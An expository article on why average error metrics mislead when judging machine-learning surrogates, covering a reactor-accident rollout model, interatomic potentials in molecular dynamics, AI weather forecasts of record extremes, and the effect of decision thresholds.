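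One-step error was also a poor guide for choosing the model's other settings. Jeong and colleagues compared 19 configurations, most of which differed from a standard one in a single setting, such as network size. The configuration with the lowest one-step squared error had the second-highest squared error in rollouts, about six times the lowest. It was one of two configurations trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing the data. The other had the highest rollout error. Each configuration was run only once, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but a sixfold difference in error is unlikely to be due to chance.

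A median rollout score can also hide failures. When the version trained on true inputs was given 30 past states instead of ten, its median R² rose from 0.899 to 0.929, but its share of failed scenarios roughly doubled, from 9.7% to 19.8%. The researchers therefore chose the number of past states with the lowest share of failures and used the median only to break ties.

### Screening rollouts by their distance from the training data

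Someone who uses the model in place of MAAP doesn't have the true answer and can't compute R². Jeong and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the rollout itself. For every predicted state z, they computed the Mahalanobis distance from the training data:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the training states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. A state is far from the training data if a variable has an unusual value or if the variables form an unusual combination, such as high pressure with a temperature that normally accompanies low pressure. The researchers averaged D over each scenario's whole rollout to get one score.

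They set the threshold at the score that 40% of rollouts fell below in half of the test scenarios, then tested it on the other 550. The rule accepted 202 rollouts and sent the other 348 to MAAP for a full simulation. Eighteen of the 550 had an R² below zero, and the rule accepted none of them. A random choice of 202 would avoid all 18 less than once in 3,000 tries. For each of the three models from the other random seeds, the rule also accepted about 37% of rollouts, none with an R² below zero.

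However, 63% of the scenarios still need the slow program. The researchers also chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on the same 1,100 scenarios, which may partly explain the clean result. They recommend a test on newly generated accidents. A short distance also doesn't prove that a rollout is accurate, because the rollout can pass only through ordinary states and still be wrong. For example, it may predict a typical accident that differs from the one taking place.

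### When R² and core temperature disagree

Engineers care less about R² than about whether and when the reactor core overheats. The researchers therefore checked the temperature of the coolant leaving the core. They counted a violation if the predicted peak was off by more than 100 kelvin, if the predicted and true temperatures first reached 1,477 kelvin more than an hour apart, or if only one of them reached it. These are the study's tolerances, not operating limits.

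On average over the four models, 8.8% of the accepted rollouts broke at least one of these criteria, although none had an R² below zero. Individual models had between 8 and 26 violations among about 200 accepted rollouts. The screen still helped somewhat. For the main model, 12.9% of accepted rollouts had a violation, compared with 21.3% of all 550 rollouts. But the distance score was only slightly better than chance at ranking scenarios by whether they had a violation. None of the accepted rollouts missed a true rise above 1,477 kelvin.

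The two standards give different results because R² combines all ten variables over the whole forecast. A half-hour temperature peak covers two of the 279 steps in one variable, or 2 of the 2,790 values in the sum. A model can therefore get the peak badly wrong and still have a high R². In the version trained only on true inputs, the median R² was 0.61 for the variables that matter for decisions about emergency measures and 0.90 for all ten variables.

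A forecast can also have a poor R² and still get the peak temperature nearly right. R² divides the squared error by how much the variables changed during that scenario, so a moderate error can produce a negative score if they changed little. Large errors in water levels or pressures can also lower the score. In the model's worst scenario, the operators lowered the pressure in the cooling system after five hours, and several pumps stopped an hour later. The R² was −1.795, but the predicted peak temperature was off by only 39.4 kelvin, well within the tolerance. The screen sent this scenario to MAAP because its distance score was 6.25, far above the threshold of about 2.25.

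A negative R² is therefore a sign that the forecast as a whole is wrong, but neither a negative nor a high R² shows whether the forecast is safe to act on. Jeong and colleagues recommend their model only for offline work, such as choosing which accident sequences to study in full, not for decisions during an accident. They tested it on one type of accident in one type of plant, and the values they treated as true were MAAP's predictions.

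### *Forces are not Enough*

Molecular dynamics has a longer record of the same problem. In a one-nanosecond simulation, a potential's errors can feed back a million times. The goal also differs from that of an accident forecast. Researchers want the simulation to stay in physically realistic states and give correct averages, such as how fast molecules diffuse. They don't expect it to reproduce each atom's path, because atoms in a liquid move chaotically. Two simulations with almost identical starting positions soon diverge, even if the forces are exact.

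Most developers in 2022 still compared potentials by their errors on energies and forces. In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained nine types of neural network on the same data and used them to simulate four small organic molecules, liquid water, a small peptide (alanine dipeptide) and LiPS, a solid that conducts lithium ions.

They counted a simulation as failed once it became unstable. For molecules, this meant that any bond was more than 0.5 ångström longer or shorter than normal. For water and LiPS, they used the radial distribution function, which describes how the density of atoms varies with distance from a given atom. A simulation became unstable when this function, averaged over one picosecond, differed from the correct one by more than a set amount. They chose loose limits to catch only collapses from which a simulation can't recover.

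The table shows the results for water after training on 10,000 structures. The stable time is averaged over five runs of up to 500 picoseconds (ps) each. The structure error is the error in the radial distribution function for oxygen atoms during the stable part of the run.

| Model | Force MAE (meV/Å) | Stable time (ps) | Structure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | 0.42 |
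| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | 0.27 |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 |
| PaiNN | 5.1 | 12 | 0.30 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 |
| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 | 0.63 |
| ForceNet | 10.9 | 7 | 0.79 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error, but its simulations collapsed after 25 ps on average. DeepPot-SE had eight times the force error, but its simulations lasted about ten times as long and got the structure of water nearly right. Stable simulations can also be inaccurate. SphereNet had the highest force error and its simulations never collapsed, but they reproduced the structure of water least accurately, and their error in the diffusion rate was almost as large as the true rate.

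On the peptide, SchNet and NequIP had almost the same force error, 217.0 and 215.6 meV/Å. NequIP completed five of its six simulations, while all of SchNet's failed almost immediately. GemNet-T had a higher force error than either but completed all six.

In other results from the same study, lower force errors accompanied better simulations. NequIP had the lowest force error on all four small molecules and was stable in every run. On LiPS, most models completed their simulations, and those with lower force errors generally predicted the diffusion of lithium better. Atoms move more slowly in this solid than in water, and its simulations lasted only 50 ps, so they had less opportunity to reach unfamiliar states.

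Fu and colleagues also found that GemNet-T's water simulations ran normally until a few atoms moved into an impossible arrangement. The model predicted extreme forces there, which threw neighbouring atoms into impossible positions, and the errors quickly spread to the whole system. This is what the simple equation would give if g were below 1 in most arrangements and far above 1 in a few. More training data of the same kind, up to 90,000 structures, didn't make GemNet-T stable, and neither did shorter time steps. The researchers suggest adding distorted structures to the training data so that a model learns to predict the forces when atoms come too close together.

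### Training for stability

Raja, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators*, found a way to correct such failures without new quantum-mechanical calculations. They first train a potential on energies and forces as usual. Then they run many simulations in parallel until a set share of them becomes unstable, and rewind the failed ones to just before the failure. From there they adjust the potential until its simulations agree with a known average property, such as the distribution of distances between atoms. They repeat the cycle several times. The quantity they minimize during the adjustment is

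(simulated average − reference average)² + λ · (energy and force error)

where λ controls how closely the potential must keep to its original training data.

For aspirin, this raised the median time that a SchNet potential stayed stable from 42 to 602 ps. The corrected potential used only 1,000 reference structures, yet it was more stable than one trained in the usual way on 50,000. For water, the researchers corrected GemNet-T, the model that had collapsed in the 2022 benchmark. The corrected model completed all five one-nanosecond simulations, while the original had completed only one. It gave a diffusion rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s, close to the reference value of 2.3, although the researchers had not trained it to match this property. The uncorrected model gave 1.3.

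The errors on held-out energies and forces rose slightly, so anyone choosing between the two versions by force MAE would pick the one that collapses. Matching the average doesn't guarantee correct forces, because many different potentials can produce the same average. To use the method, researchers also have to know in advance which property will reveal the failure.

Force error can also fall during a single training run without the simulations becoming more stable. *Beyond Force Metrics* (2025) reports that the force MAE fell smoothly as training went on, but some simulations broke down sooner late in training than they had earlier. This result is based on three simulations per point.

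### Potentials that conserve energy

Some potentials fail more slowly, by adding or removing energy. An isolated set of atoms has a constant total energy. If a model's forces are wrong, the true energy E of the simulated atoms changes at the rate

dE/dt = Σ vᵢ · (Fᵢ,model − Fᵢ,true)

where vᵢ is the velocity of atom i and the dot means that only the part of the force error along the atom's motion counts. A large error at right angles to the motion does nothing to the energy, while a small one along it does. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, demonstrated this on 474 atoms where lithium metal meets a battery electrolyte. They started from the same positions with the same total kinetic energy and changed only the directions in which the atoms moved. After a quarter of a femtosecond, one choice of directions had an 11.6%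 larger maximum force error but had changed the energy by 36.1% less. The test covers at most a single femtosecond, so it establishes the principle and not how much such errors matter in a long simulation.

A potential can avoid a steady gain or loss of energy by computing forces as the slope of a single energy function. The energy it assigns to a set of atoms then depends only on their positions, so moving the atoms around a loop and back to the start can't create energy. Some developers instead train a network to output the forces directly, which is faster. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) measured the effect in simulations of water whose temperature should have stayed steady. One direct-force model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond, and the general-purpose model Orb heated it about ten times as fast. A thermostat, which keeps a simulation at a fixed temperature, can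 hide the problem. GemNet-dT, which predicts forces directly, did well on LiPS with a thermostat but failed to conserve energy without one.

In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025), Fu, Wood and colleagues showed that smaller design choices can have the same effect. They built a potential called eSEN and changed one feature of it at a time. One version predicted forces directly. Another used only a limited number of each atom's nearest neighbours, a common way to save time. A third left out the function that makes an atom's influence fade smoothly to zero at the model's maximum range. On a large set of inorganic materials, the original and these three versions all had force MAEs between 43.6 and 44.7 meV/Å, but only the original conserved energy in simulations.

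The neighbour limit does its damage through tiny jumps. When two distant atoms swap places in the order of distance, one drops out of the calculation and the other enters it, and the predicted energy jumps. Forces are slopes, and the slope can be right on both sides of a jump, so the force error doesn't register it. A simulation does, because it crosses such jumps again and again. For the usual method of moving the atoms, Fu, Wood and colleagues cite a mathematical bound on the drift in energy over a simulation of length T with time step Δt:

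|E(T) − E(0)| ≤ C · Δt² + C_N · Δtᴺ · T

The first term is a small fluctuation that doesn't grow with time. The second grows with the length of the simulation. N is the number of times the energy function can be differentiated smoothly, so a smoother function allows a higher N and a smaller long-term drift. This limit on drift isn't guaranteed for a function with jumps.

Developers have since built smoothness into their models. The Orb team released a version that computes forces from energy and has no neighbour limit, and *Orb-v3* (2025) reports that only this version, of the four compared, strictly conserves energy. The version with both direct forces and a neighbour limit drifted the most. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) describes another remedy, which keeps a limit on neighbours but makes atoms enter and leave the calculation gradually. *FlashMD* (2025) predicts where the atoms will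 be several femtoseconds later without computing forces. It also drifted until its developers added a correction that restores the original energy.

The average error is more informative for potentials that pass the energy test. Fu, Wood and colleagues compared test errors with errors in vibrational entropy and thermal conductivity, two properties that depend on how atoms vibrate. The test errors correlated strongly with these errors among potentials that conserved energy, and less strongly when the other potentials were included. For example, a direct-force potential called eqV2 had nearly the same energy MAE as eSEN, 0.036 versus 0.033 eV per atom, but its error in thermal conductivity was almost five times as high. They conclude that developers who first check for energy conservation may be able to use the test error in place of slower tests.

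That conclusion is reasonable for vibrations, which involve small movements around the atoms' resting positions, but not for rare events or collapse. GemNet-T computes forces from energy and conserved energy on LiPS, yet its simulation of water collapsed. Atoms can also move into a false arrangement, like the one in silver gallium selenide, without breaking any conservation law.

### Stability in 2026

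Low force errors still fail to predict stability, even among potentials trained for a single material. Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues trained five potentials on a cluster of 149 cadmium, selenium and chlorine atoms in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026). They attempted a one-nanosecond simulation with each potential. If the simulation failed, they added structures chosen by active learning to the training data and tried again.

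| Model | Force MAE (meV/Å) | Structures added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 95 | unstable |
| MACE | 24 | 34 | stable for 1 ns |
| NequIP | 28 | 0 | stable for 1 ns |
| PaiNN | 34 | 100 | unstable |
| SchNet | 89 | not stated | failed within 40 ps |

Allegro had less than half of NequIP's force error but never became stable, while NequIP was stable from the start. The test set may explain why force error was a poor guide to stability. The researchers took all 3,000 structures from a single 7.5 ps simulation, using 1,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Most test structures were therefore only a few femtoseconds away from a training structure, whereas the models' simulations ran more than 100 times as long as the original one. The ranking is also less certain than the table suggests, because it comes from one cluster at one temperature and one starting structure.

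*UniFFBench* (2025) found a similar mismatch in potentials meant to cover many materials. Their energy and force errors early in a simulation had little relation to whether it later stayed stable. Not all of the benchmark's failures are collapses, because it also counts a completed simulation as a failure if a predicted property differs from experiment by more than 100%.

Developers now test stability routinely. *MLIPAudit* (2025) includes simulations of large biological molecules and checks them for sudden jumps in temperature and for hydrogen atoms that drift away. *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations* (Eastman, Pretti and Markland, 2026) includes only potentials that conserve energy. It simulates a molecule in water at 400 kelvin, hotter than most users would need, to expose any weakness sooner. *E2Former-V3* (2026) introduces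 a new potential and tests it with simulations of up to one nanosecond and a separate check that atoms repel each other at short distances.

The first two of these tests last 100 ps, which may be too short. In Raja and colleagues' water simulations, those run with the uncorrected GemNet-T stayed stable for a median of 312 ps, so the model would usually have passed a 100 ps test and then failed in a longer simulation.

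## Why training on squared error mutes extremes: weather forecasts

AI weather models also forecast by rollout. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, predicts the atmosphere in six-hour steps for up to ten days. Besides accumulating errors, such models can underpredict extremes because of their training objective. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and the average of several possible storms is weaker than any of them.

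### The mean and the median as targets

If an uncertain outcome Y has mean m, the expected squared error of a forecast a is

E[(a − Y)²] = (a − m)² + variance of Y

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when a equals m. For absolute error, raising the forecast a little moves it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the best forecast is the median.

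Suppose a storm will raise the wind speed by 20 metres per second (m/s) in one of three towns, each equally likely, and leave the other two calm. The table shows the errors summed over the three towns and averaged over the three possible outcomes.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm in one town | 533 | 26.7 |
| A third of the storm in every town | 267 | 26.7 |
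| No storm | 400 | 20 |

Forecasting a weak storm in all three towns minimises the expected squared error, even though that can't happen. Forecasting no storm minimises the expected absolute error, because each town is more likely than not to stay calm. The only realistic forecast, a full-strength storm in one town, has the highest expected squared error. If the storm hits a different town, the forecast misses the wind there and predicts wind that never comes in the first town. The total squared error is then 800, twice that of forecasting no storm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

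### How much variability the best forecast keeps

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how strongly squared error favours smoothing. Let the outcome Y have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The forecast X also has a mean of 0, its standard deviation is σ, and its correlation with Y is ρ. Then

E[(X − Y)²] = σ² + 1 − 2ρσ = (σ − ρ)² + 1 − ρ²

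For a given correlation, the error is lowest when σ = ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with half the real variability has an error of 0.75, while one with realistic variability has an error of 1.0, the same as a forecast that never changes. At a correlation of 0.9, the lowest possible error is 0.19, and a forecast with realistic variability has an error of 0.20. Smoothing therefore reduces the error most where the weather is hard to predict, which is at long lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made) and for small features.

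Subich and colleagues applied the formula to whole weather maps by splitting each map into waves of different lengths. They then trained a coarse version of GraphCast and followed its temperature forecasts for waves about 400 km long. After the first adjustments, the ratio of predicted to real wave strength closely tracked the correlation between the predicted and real waves, as the formula implies.

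They also changed the training objective to remove the incentive. The squared error above can be rewritten as

(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The second term rewards a model for lowering σ when ρ is below 1. Subich and colleagues replaced the σ in that term with the larger of σ² and 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the forecast with half the real variability now scores 1.25, while the realistic one still scores 1.0. They retrained the existing GraphCast network with this objective, which took the equivalent of about 26 days on one graphics processor. The size of the smallest features it represented realistically fell from 1,250 km to 160 km, and it predicted the strength of tropical cyclones and extreme surface winds better, so the architecture had not prevented sharp forecasts. But if two versions of a model have the same correlation with the real weather, the sharper one has a higher RMSE, so anyone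 who ranks models by RMSE will tend to reject this kind of fix.

Other models trained on squared error have the same weakness. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models with very different designs and found that all those trained on squared error lost fine-scale variation.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For each of 244,450 grid cells on land outside Antarctica, they took the most extreme value for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years most of the models were trained on. They counted anything beyond that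 value in a test year as a record. They checked every cell twice a day in 2020 and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

Heat records made up about one in 1,100 of the cases, so even if a model's errors on them were three times its overall RMSE, they would account for less than 1% of its total squared error.

The study compared GraphCast and two other AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had lower RMSEs than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models had lower RMSEs for wind. But HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest for short forecasts and smaller beyond five days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated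 how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The results for 2018 were similar.

Zhang and colleagues see this as a failure to extrapolate. In their view, the AI forecasts behave as if capped near the most extreme value in the training data, while HRES can forecast beyond that value because it uses the laws of physics. They expected AI models that predict a range of outcomes to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same historical data.

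### Two objections to the comparison

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in October that much of the reported weakness comes from the design of the comparison. Their first objection is that the two kinds of forecast have different targets. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one way the weather could develop and may hit an extreme, overshoot it or miss it. The AI model's training favors muted forecasts, so a muted forecast isn't evidence that the model has failed to learn about extremes.

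The second objection is to selecting test cases by their outcomes. Suppose a town's record temperature is 40 °C, and each of 100 summer days has a 20% chance of 41 °C and an 80% chance of 36 °C. The forecasters know only these odds. The temperature exceeds 40 °C on 20 of the days.

| Forecast | Records predicted | RMSE on all days (°C) | RMSE on record days (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean, 37 °C | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
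| The mean plus 2 °C | 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Always 41 °C | 100 | 4.5 | 0 |
| One possible outcome, drawn at random | about 20 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

A forecaster who predicts the mean does best over all days, but on record days one who adds 2 °C to every forecast does better, and one who predicts a record every day does better still. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, writing that if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday business example, in which a shop runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether the forecast had warned of it. Even a sound forecast of demand will look too low on the days when the strawberries sell out. Sorting test cases by their true values, as Hu and colleagues did for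 their molecular severity groups, carries a similar risk.

Selecting only record-breaking days can also make the errors grow with the margin by which the record is broken. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a perfect forecast of the mean falls short on outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold can't reduce the expected shortfall when the information behind the forecast stays the same. If the possible temperatures are normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the average shortfall is 3.1 °C on days more than 2 °C hotter than the forecast and 4.7 °C on days more than 4 °C hotter. A growing shortfall alone therefore doesn't show that anything caps the forecast.

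The last row of the table shows that the first objection explains only part of the result. A randomly drawn outcome gives about the right number of records, which the mean can't do, so the difference in targets can explain why AI models predict too few. But the random draw has a larger error than the mean on record days. Its average shortfall on those days is the same 4 °C, but its expected squared error is higher by the variance of the possible outcomes, whichever outcomes the evaluator selects. If HRES were a random draw from the distribution whose mean the AI models predict, it would have done worse than they did on the records.

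Something else must have helped HRES. It may have had better information about extremes or run hotter in these situations, or the data used as the truth may have favoured it. Wessel and colleagues found that for record-breaking heat in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the mean of ECMWF's set of lower-resolution simulations more than 80% of the time. A random draw from a symmetric distribution would exceed the mean about half of the time.

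The table also shows why ordinary RMSE rankings exaggerate the lead of AI models. The mean and the random draw use the same information, but the mean has the lower RMSE over all days. Training on squared error pushes AI models toward that lower RMSE, while physics-based models aren't optimized for it.

### Which data count as the truth

Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of comparing each system with the data it starts from, using ERA5 for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and ECMWF's operational analysis (its estimate of the weather when a forecast begins) for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the test with two-day forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid and compared all four systems with the same data. The table gives their RMSEs, with record cases identified using ERA5.

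| System | All cases, ERA5 | All cases, operational analysis | Records, ERA5 | Records, operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat (°C)** | | | | |
| HRES | 1.60 | 0.96 | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| **Wind (m/s)** | | | | |
| HRES | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 0.59 | 0.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
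| Pangu-Weather | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, the ranking depends on the data used to score the forecasts. All three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5 and lose to it when scored against the operational analysis, both on records and on all cases. The original study's comparison corresponds to comparing HRES's 0.87 with GraphCast's 1.42.

For wind, however, the average does hide a weakness. Measured against ERA5, the AI models have lower errors than HRES over all cases but higher errors on record-breaking winds. HRES also does better on these records when the forecasts are measured against the operational analysis.

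Part of HRES's advantage on wind came from predicting more records. It predicted 4,438, compared with 2,676 in ERA5 and 1,210 in GraphCast's forecasts. HRES correctly predicted 43% of ERA5's wind records, weighted by area, while GraphCast predicted 22%. But only 25% of the records HRES predicted occurred, compared with 62% of GraphCast's. A user who is more concerned about missed storms than false alarms might reasonably choose HRES.

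Zhang and colleagues anticipated the forecaster's dilemma and warned against judging models only by their errors on records. They repeated the test on cases where HRES and an operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. This result is harder to dismiss because the developers had trained this version of GraphCast partly on the operational analysis, but it is based on far fewer cases. In a similar test with the ERA5 version of GraphCast, Van Velthoven and colleagues again found that which model did best for heat depended on the data. For wind, all three AI models had lower errors than HRES against ERA5, but results against the operational analysis were mixed.

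### Scores that don't reward exaggeration

Forecasters can avoid the dilemma by giving probabilities, which are then scored on every case. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, and the share of its members above a threshold serves as the probability of exceeding it. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is that probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For the 100 summer days, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of a record every day scores 0.16, while one who always says 0% scores 0.20 and one who always says 100% scores 0.80. No other constant probability would score lower than 0.16. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe.

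The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole range of outcomes. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error. To focus on extremes, researchers integrate only over values of z above a threshold t, such as the old record. This threshold-weighted score stays proper because it still uses every case. A forecast that gives a high probability of a record loses points whenever no record occurs.

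Such scores can also be used for models that predict a single value. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converts the forecasts of HRES and the same three AI models into probabilities by fitting, for each place and lead time, the distributions with the lowest average CRPS. The only condition is that a higher forecast cannot lead to a lower distribution. This undoes muting, because a model that halves every departure from normal but keeps the departures in the right order gets the same distributions as a model with realistic departures.

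GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extreme temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall in most settings. Setting the thresholds at historical records hardly changed the ranking, and scoring against ECMWF's own analysis gave broadly similar results. The AI models had therefore muted the extremes without losing the information needed to anticipate them. However, Biegert and colleagues fitted and scored the distributions on the same data, so the scores measure how much information the forecasts contain. A user correcting future forecasts would do somewhat worse.

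### AI ensembles and record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared only ensembles, to avoid the difference in targets. They tested two AI systems from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also tested the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw forecasts. They treated the operational analysis as the truth and defined a heat record as any temperature above the ERA5 maximum for that place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017.

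| Measure for heat records | ECMWF ensemble | Corrected ECMWF ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The ranges in the first row cover the different lead times. For about two in five records, none of the raw ECMWF ensemble's 50 members predicted a high enough temperature. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any of the 50 members had predicted either 36 or 12 hours earlier, but the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

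The first row covers only cases where a record fell, which is the weakness that Wessel and colleagues criticize. An ensemble that predicts too many records will miss few of them. The corrected ECMWF ensemble predicted about 1.4 records for each one that occurred. The AI ensembles missed about as few, but overprediction doesn't explain their advantage, because they predicted nearly the right number and had better Brier scores, which take false alarms into account.

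The choice of data also affected the results. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score for records than the AI ensembles three days ahead, but not three and a half days ahead, when it was daytime over most land. Temperatures from 5,778 weather stations gave a more independent test. Against the station data, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for records were 7% to 19% better than ECMWF's at these two lead times. The AI ensembles still missed 50% to 52% of station records completely, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF.

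The study covers only heat, a single year and the version of the ECMWF ensemble running at the time. Wessel and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI models have trouble extrapolating, but they conclude that any such trouble doesn't currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the test to cold and wind, with four AI ensembles on a coarser grid in the same year. Against ERA5, all four had threshold-weighted scores 18% to 41% better than ECMWF's for heat and cold records two days ahead. For wind records, three scored 16% to 19% better, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

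Better scores did not always mean better forecasts of records. WeatherNext 2's score for heat was 21% better than ECMWF's two days ahead, but about 99% of the gain came from cases in which no record fell, where it raised fewer false alarms. When a record did fall, it did about as well as ECMWF. An average can also hide a strength. Two of the AI ensembles had overall CRPS values for wind almost 20% worse than ECMWF's, yet they were among the three with better scores for wind records.

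These results are hard to reconcile with a general limit on AI forecasts. Garg and colleagues present a proof that every model trained on past data underestimates record-breaking extremes, and that the error grows with the margin by which the record is broken. WeatherNext 2 was trained on past data, but it predicted slightly more heat records than occurred. The evidence that models mute extremes is much stronger for single-value forecasts trained on squared error.

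### Field errors and physical structure

A forecast can have a low RMSE for wind, temperature and humidity separately and still combine them in ways that don't match the real atmosphere. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, tested this on 820 heat, cold, rain and tropical cyclone events from 2022 to 2025. They calculated 25 physical quantities, such as how fast winds bring moisture into a region or how air circulates around the centre of a cyclone. For each quantity, they compared the forecast with ERA5 and converted the error E into a score of

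100 · exp[−(E/S)²]

where S is a fixed scale for that quantity. A perfect match scores 100. The researchers tested six AI models and GFS, the main physics-based forecast of the US weather service.

RMSE was a good general guide to physical structure. In all 28 combinations of the seven systems and four kinds of event, the events with lower RMSEs also had higher physics scores. Some agreement was inevitable, because the physical quantities come from the same kinds of forecast fields as the RMSE, and both use ERA5 as the reference.

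The two measures also ranked the seven systems similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.70 for tropical cyclones. During a cyclone named Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had RMSEs within 10% of each other on all 15 variables the researchers checked, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points out of 100. In one heat event, Aurora's RMSE was 26% higher than FourCastNet 3's, yet its physics score was also higher, at 59 compared with 46. Wang and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such disagreements are.

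Even the physics scores can hide a localized weakness. The AI model FengWu had the highest overall score and was best for heat, cold and rain, but it came fifth of seven for tropical cyclones. Its score for the winds near a cyclone's centre was 70, compared with 87 for Aurora. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the strongest winds there, so a high score doesn't mean a model gets a cyclone's peak intensity right. The benchmark also includes only events that happened, so it doesn't penalize a model for predicting a cyclone that never forms.

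## When small errors fall near a decision threshold: crystal stability and blood glucose

Many users base their decisions only on whether a prediction is above or below a limit, such as whether a reactor core will pass 1,477 kelvin. A large error is harmless if the prediction stays on the correct side, while a tiny one can reverse the decision if the true value is close to the limit. The expected-cost argument for averages relies on harm growing with the size of the error, so it doesn't apply to these decisions.

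### The chance of a wrong decision

Let m be the distance between the true value and the limit. If the model's errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the chance that the prediction lands on the wrong side is

Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ at 0.05, the chance is about 2% when m is 0.10, 16% when it is 0.05 and 42% when it is 0.01. For a case exactly at the limit it is 50%, however accurate the model.

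The number of wrong decisions therefore depends on how many cases lie near the limit. Suppose this model judges 10,000 cases. If they are spread evenly from 0.5 below the limit to 0.5 above it, the model will get about 400 wrong. If they all lie within 0.1 of the limit, it will get about 1,950 wrong. Its MAE is 0.04 with both sets.

A simple rule connects wrong decisions to the MAE. An error of +0.03 pushes a case over the limit only if the true value is less than 0.03 below it. So if there are ρ cases per unit of distance around the limit, an error of size |e| on all of them would reverse ρ · |e| decisions. Averaging over the model's errors gives

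expected number of wrong decisions = ρ · MAE

When cases are evenly spread and errors are similar everywhere, MAE ranks models correctly even for yes-or-no decisions. However, the MAE that matters is the one near the decision threshold. An overall MAE also includes errors on cases so far from the threshold that no realistic error could change the decision.

### From a crystal's energy to a verdict

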